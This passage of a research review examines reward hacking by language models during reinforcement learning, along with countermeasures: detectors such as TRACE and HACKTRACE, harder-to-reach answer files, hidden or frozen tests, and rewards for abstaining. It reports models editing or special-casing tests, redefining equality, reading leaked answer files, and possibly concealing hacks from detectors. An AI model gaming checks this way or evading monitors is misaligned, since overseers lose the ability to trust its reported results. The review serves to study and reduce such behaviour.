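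Using the score once, as a filter, puts less pressure on the model to evade detection. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled responses, kept those with correct answers, and trained further on the ones that a detector judged honest. In mathematics, true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 35.0% with the TRACE filter and to 32.0% with random selection. Training without any loophole gave 48.4%. In code, the TRACE filter lowered accuracy from 19.6% to 15.4%, slightly below the result of random selection. About 71% of the mathematics responses that TRACE kept were honest by the counterfactual test, so the model still trained on many hacks.

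*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated method despite its name, did train against a detector throughout reinforcement learning. Its 8-billion-parameter model solved programming problems in up to three turns, and in one version of the environment it could edit the tests. Small classifiers scored the model's internal states as it wrote, and their score was subtracted from the reward during GRPO training. Cheats made up 82 to 91% of passing solutions without a strong penalty and 1 to 5% with one. Under the strong penalty, the model still wrote correct honest solutions, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed.

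Part of this success comes from training the classifiers on attempts to hack, whether or not they passed. Jiang and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on successful exploits were poor at recognising attempts in general, with AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 where tests were editable, compared with 0.962 to 0.998 for those trained on attempts. TRACE also misses failed hacks, by design. It gives a hack a score of 0 if all its forced answers fail, so a penalty on the score would not penalise failed hacks.

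The result weakens the general expectation that models always learn to evade a detector they train against, but it doesn't show whether they would learn to evade TRACE. Jiang and colleagues trained their classifiers on more than 130,000 labelled attempts from the same model, whereas TRACE needs no labels. The hacks in their experiments were also harder to disguise than the use of a leaked answer. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of its hacks did so, and the model has to write such an edit however it reasons about it. A model using a leaked answer only has to write the same number that an honest solution would have reached.

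## Changing the price of hacks and of honest work

If models hack because a hack takes less effort than an honest solution, they should hack less when the hack takes more effort. Two groups tested this by making a planted hack harder without changing the task. Wang and colleagues did this during reinforcement learning, and the model took longer to learn the hack. Roth and colleagues did it with already trained models, which hacked less often and in two cases stopped altogether.

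### Leaked answers that take arithmetic to read

Wang and colleagues, who built the TRACE detector, replaced the leaked answer with a small calculation, for example 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics questions, with hints that took zero, one, two or three steps of arithmetic to turn into the answer. With the plain answer, the reward nearly reached its maximum within a few training steps. Each added step of arithmetic slowed the rise, but all four runs ended at about the same reward, near 1.0.

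They take this as support for the idea that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to exploit than the task is to solve. But even the hardest hint was probably easy compared with the question. If so, hacking was never harder than honest work, and the experiment can't show whether the model would stop hacking if it were. The added length was also small. In the running example, three steps of arithmetic might stretch the 100-token hack to 150 tokens, which moves the break-even length penalty by about 1%.

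A simple model of training shows why the runs could differ in speed and still end in the same place. Let *h* be the share of rollouts that hack, and Δ the hack's lead over honest attempts in average reward. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, each update shifts the log-odds of hacking by an amount proportional to

$$h(1-h)\,\Delta$$

The sign of Δ determines which behaviour takes over, and *h* strongly affects how long that takes. With the same Δ, a hack that starts in 1% of rollouts needs about eight times as many updates to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%. The arithmetic probably made successful uses of the hint rarer at first, but using the hint still passed more often than solving the problem.

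### An answer file that is harder to find

Roth and colleagues used Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The answer was in a file that the model could open, and they counted any reading of that file as a hack. They hid it at six levels of difficulty:

| Level | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| 0 | In the home directory, and the prompt gives its location |
| 1 | In the home directory, among decoy files |
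| 2 | One folder down |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level |
| 4 | In a denser file system with more decoys |
| 5 | As at level 4, but encrypted, with the key in another folder |

Five models each made 30 attempts at each level. Hack rates fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked in every attempt at level 0 and in none at any higher level.

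The effort of hacking can hardly explain such a sudden drop. The hack at level 1 needs only one more command than at level 0, to list the files in a folder, and file commands don't use up guesses in the game. But the prompt at level 0 tells the model that the answer file exists, which a model might also take as permission to read it, while at level 1 the model has to think of looking for the file. The steps from level 1 to level 5 are a better test of effort, because the model has to search more folders and finally decrypt the file.

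Roth and colleagues also made the games harder to win honestly. In the Tower of Hanoi, they increased the number of disks from three to seven, which lengthens the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127. In Wordle, they cut the number of guesses from six to two, which makes an honest game shorter but much harder to win. They ran ten games for each combination of model, game and difficulty, and most models hacked more as the difficulty rose. Hacking therefore increased when honest play became less likely to succeed, even where it didn't become longer.

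### A delay in training and a drop at test time

The two experiments measure different things because a finished model doesn't learn from a successful hack. Its hack rate shows only how often it finds and uses the hack. During training, every hack that scores above the group average makes later hacks more likely, so a rare hack can become the usual response.

In the LeetCode experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to replace the test function. It hacked so rarely before training that a test of 30 attempts would have found no hack 97% of the time, yet training made hacking its usual response. Similarly, finding no hacks in 30 attempts at one of Roth and colleagues' levels is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Even if the true rate were only 1%, 72% of training batches of 128 rollouts would contain at least one hack.

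A developer who hides an answer file more deeply can therefore expect fewer hacks from a model that has finished training, but can't assume that a model in training will never find the file. Wang and colleagues' runs were long enough for the hack to take over in every condition, but a delay is enough to prevent hacking if training ends before that happens.

### Hacks that are short but hard to find

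EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a case in which the delay lasted throughout training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of faulty checker. The checker with the easiest fault accepts any program that contains a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the program, so the program can replace those inputs with cases that have known answers. The problem descriptions contain clues to the fault, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

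The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the number of turns, the mix of faults and the training settings. In the run they show, hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward. They measured hacking as the difference between the scores from the faulty checker and from a secure one. Part of that difference came from honest programs with bugs that the faulty checker missed, so the models learned real hacks even more slowly. They learned to hack faster only when the prompt told them to look for hacks.

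A comment containing the right string is about the shortest hack possible, but the model has to work out the string from a clue, and the same string doesn't help on a task with a different fault. If the 26 faults were equally common, one memorised exploit would work on about 4% of tasks. In the LeetCode environment, the same loophole was open in every task, and a smaller model of the same family learned to exploit it within 100 steps.

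EleutherAI suspects instead that Qwen 3 models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. To check, the researchers trained models directly on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Since both models were equally able to find hacks, they differed in how readily they looked for them.

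### Lowering the hack's pass rate

Developers can reduce the advantage of hacking by lowering the hack's pass rate, penalising detected hacks, giving honest attempts a larger budget, or rewarding the model for admitting failure. Lowering the pass rate has the broadest effect, because a hack that rarely passes gains little from being short. The table shows how strong the pressure on length can become in the running example before the hack earns more reward than the honest solution.

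| Hack's pass rate | Honest attempts that must finish under a cap | Highest charge per token on correct responses | Highest charge per tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 0.000043 | 0.0026 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.00013 | 0.0079 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.00021 | 0.013 |
| 2% | 3% | 0.00024 | 0.015 |

If the hack passes 10% of the time instead of 50%, a developer can set the per-token penalty about five times higher. Lowering the pass rate further leaves little room to raise the penalty, because at 0.00025 per token it cancels the whole reward for a correct 4,000-token solution, however often the hack passes.

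The most direct way to lower a hack's pass rate is to hide the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told models to follow the specification, so any pass was a cheat. When the models couldn't see the tests, their cheating almost never succeeded, but they also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. This trade is still worthwhile in the running example. If hiding the tests cut the hack's pass rate to 2% and the honest one from 60% to 50%, honest attempts would still pass more often than hacks as long as more than 4% of the honest attempts finished.

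Read-only tests are a compromise. They restored performance on the original tasks and prevented models from editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by making such edits. Models could still write special cases for the test inputs or redefine the equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

How well hidden tests work depends on their coverage. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. On the 145 problems with sound tests, no hardcoded solution passed the withheld tests, but three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions did because the tests sampled the possible inputs poorly. Four honest solutions by the three agents also failed, each on a single withheld test.

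On nine other problems, the tests contradicted the specification or accepted only one of several valid outputs, so honest solutions that met the specification could still fail. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded outputs on four of these nine and on one of the 145. Hiding such tests wouldn't help honest work, because no amount of honest effort would reliably earn the reward.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, protect the tests by dividing the work between two agents. One writes a test for the reported bug, the harness freezes it, and the other repairs the code without being able to change the test. In training, the repair agent gets:

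- 0 for an invalid patch, including one that modifies tests;
- 0.1 for a valid patch that fails the selected test;
- 0.2 for passing that test but not the full official suite;
- 1.0 for passing both after a revision, or 1.5 at the first attempt.

The 0.1 reward for an honest failure, though small, lets training discourage test edits even when no rollout solves the task. If one rollout in a group of eight edits the tests and earns 0 while the other seven fail honestly, the edit gets an advantage of −2.65 and each honest failure gets +0.38. If honest failures also earned 0, all eight advantages would be zero, and training would not discourage the edit. A drawback is that a careless patch earns the same 0.1 as a serious attempt that fails.

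A frozen test can also be wrong, and then it makes honest work harder. The untrained 35-billion-parameter model solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without generated tests and only 57.3% with frozen tests that the same model had written. Tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the rate to 65.3%. Only 22.2% of the untrained model's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix. Training raised this share to 62.2%, and the trained pair of agents solved 72.6% of the tasks. Using the pair requires running an additional agent and more rounds of revision.

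### Penalising the hacks that a detector catches

If a detector reads each response and detected hacks earn 0, the hack's average reward in the running example becomes 0.5 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of hacks caught. Zhong and colleagues tested language-model monitors that caught 86 to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42 to 65% on tasks in large repositories. At 42%, the hack would still earn 0.29 on average, almost the same as honest attempts under a 4,000-token cap (0.30).

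Detectors also wrongly flag honest work. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, built a judge for science questions that flags right answers reached by guessing, searching or recall instead of a derivation. Measured against human experts' judgments, it caught 61% of such hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. With these error rates, the hack in the running example would earn 0.20 and capped honest attempts would earn 0.25, about a sixth less than they would without the false flags.

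These figures assume that the detector catches every kind of hack equally often. If it instead catches the same 61% of hacks every time because of how they look, and never catches the rest, the rest still earn 0.50 and training favours them. This is one way a penalty could lead to the concealment that Wang and colleagues expect. Jiang and colleagues' penalty did not lead to concealment, but the hacks in their study are hard to disguise.

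### More room for honest solutions

Raising the response cap in the running example from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens puts honest attempts back ahead of the hack. If lengths follow the lognormal curve used earlier, the average honest attempt then grows from 3,000 tokens to about 5,800, which nearly doubles the compute needed to generate it. The longest response a batch may have to wait for also becomes four times as long. For agents, forced submission recovers part of the lost reward without lengthening attempts.

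Larger budgets can also help models hack. Zhong and colleagues compared a single submission with up to ten, with feedback on the failed tests after each. Averaged over the models, the extra submissions raised the pass rate on possible repository tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks made impossible by contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. An extra attempt at an impossible task can only fail or cheat, so these figures don't show the net effect on ordinary work. They do support the concern that larger budgets give an agent more chances to hack after honest attempts fail.

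A developer who wants shorter rollouts can run an independent check before penalizing length. Tao and colleagues do this in training their test-writing agent. A test earns a positive reward only if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the official fix, which the agent never sees. The reward then rises with how well the test separates correct from incorrect patches. The length rule applies last and halves the reward of any rollout more than eight turns longer than the shortest.

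An agent could write a one-line test that always fails. The test would fail on the faulty code, as required, but also on the fixed code, so it would earn 0 despite being short. Length penalties that rely on an ordinary checker, including adaptive ones, lack this protection.

This method needs an official fix and a set of patches already labelled correct or incorrect, which most tasks don't have. Its length rule also gives only 0.5 to a perfect test that took nine more turns than the shortest rollout, which is what a quick test earns if it misjudges some of the patches.

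### Paying for an admission of failure

Under a pass-or-fail reward, admitting failure earns no more than a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues conjecture that this makes hacking a rational policy, because guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar argument about outcome rewards in general. It cites a benchmark of 20 datasets where training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by 24% on average.

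Ren and colleagues' evaluations fit the conjecture, though they did not train models to test it. Hacks made up 2.2% of answers to easy questions, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on the hardest set. They then tried prompts that forbade shortcuts and let the model reply that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The table shows the results, in per cent, for three strong models on 1,008 answers per prompt.

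| Prompt | Correct | Hacked | Correct without a hack | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0 |
| States the grading rule, allows legitimate search | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Requires a planned derivation and labelled guesses | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

The milder prompt almost halved hacking without reducing honest correct answers. The strictest one cut hacking by more than two thirds but also reduced honest answers, especially in physics, where they fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. Because every prompt combined a ban on shortcuts with the option to decline, the experiment can't separate their effects.

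Zhong and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of letting a model stop. Their usual prompt already told models to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, but the program still made them continue for a fixed number of turns. When models could end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention, GPT-5's cheating rate on repository tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly, presumably because models sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

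These models were no longer learning, and they received no reward for stopping. During training, stopping would need a reward. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a fixed reward above 0 and at most 1 to any response that ends in a special abstention token, and adjusts the size of that reward to control how often the model abstains. The next table applies such a reward to the running example with a 4,000-token cap.

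| Reward for reporting failure | Reports failure at once | Hack | Honest attempt that never reports | Honest attempt that reports every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

If the model can't tell when it has failed, no reward for taking the exit works here. The reward must exceed 0.50 to beat the hack, and then giving up at once also beats an honest attempt. If the model recognises every failure and reports it before reaching the cap, a reward of about 0.29 is enough. Real models fall between these two cases.

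The last column also assumes that a hacking model can't check whether its hack worked. If it can run the tests, it can try the hack and report failure when the hack fails, which earns 0.65 when the reward for reporting failure is 0.3. Rewarding honesty therefore works much better when the tests are hidden. If hiding them cut the hack's pass rate to 10%, any reward between 0.10 and 0.30 for reporting failure would make it better than hacking, and trying honestly would still be better than giving up at once.

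*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows what happens when the reward for abstaining is too high. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered grade-school problems for a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for saying "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. It was right 70.1% of the time, so answering and abstaining earned the same reward on average at λ = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. After GRPO's normalisation, this is equivalent to a reward of 0.70 for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

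At a quarter of the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1 to 3% of held-out problems. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had not learned which problems it could solve. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it still answered 94% of the problems after 100 steps, probably because the incentive to abstain was weak and training was short.

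GRPO makes it hard to control how strongly a reward for reporting failure affects training. If one rollout in a group of eight reports failure and the other seven are wrong, the report gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.01 or 0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *KARL* (2026), a paper on a method for training models on factual questions, found that such groups have the most influence on how a model learns to abstain, and that a fixed reward for abstaining can make the model abstain almost always early in training. Once every rollout in a group abstains, all advantages are zero and the model can't recover. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) lists several other projects that ran into this "abstention trap" or vanishing updates.

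One approach is to vary the reward for abstaining with the task. *TIAR* (2026) starts with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a model should abstain whenever its chance of success is below half. It then adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the success rate across a group of attempts at the task, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. In an environment with a loophole, though, hacks that pass would raise the measured success rate and so lower the reward for abstaining.

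An admission of failure can be as short as a hack, so pressure to be brief can also favour admitting failure. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewarded shorter reasoning in four model families and then gave them questions that lacked necessary information. The share of these questions that the models correctly declined to answer rose by 17.5 percentage points on average. A simple length penalty also made models less able to reason at greater length when a prompt called for it.

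None of this helps much once a hack reliably passes. In a group with one passing hack, one admission of failure with a reward of 0.2, and six wrong answers, the hack gets an advantage of +2.59 and the admission gets +0.15.
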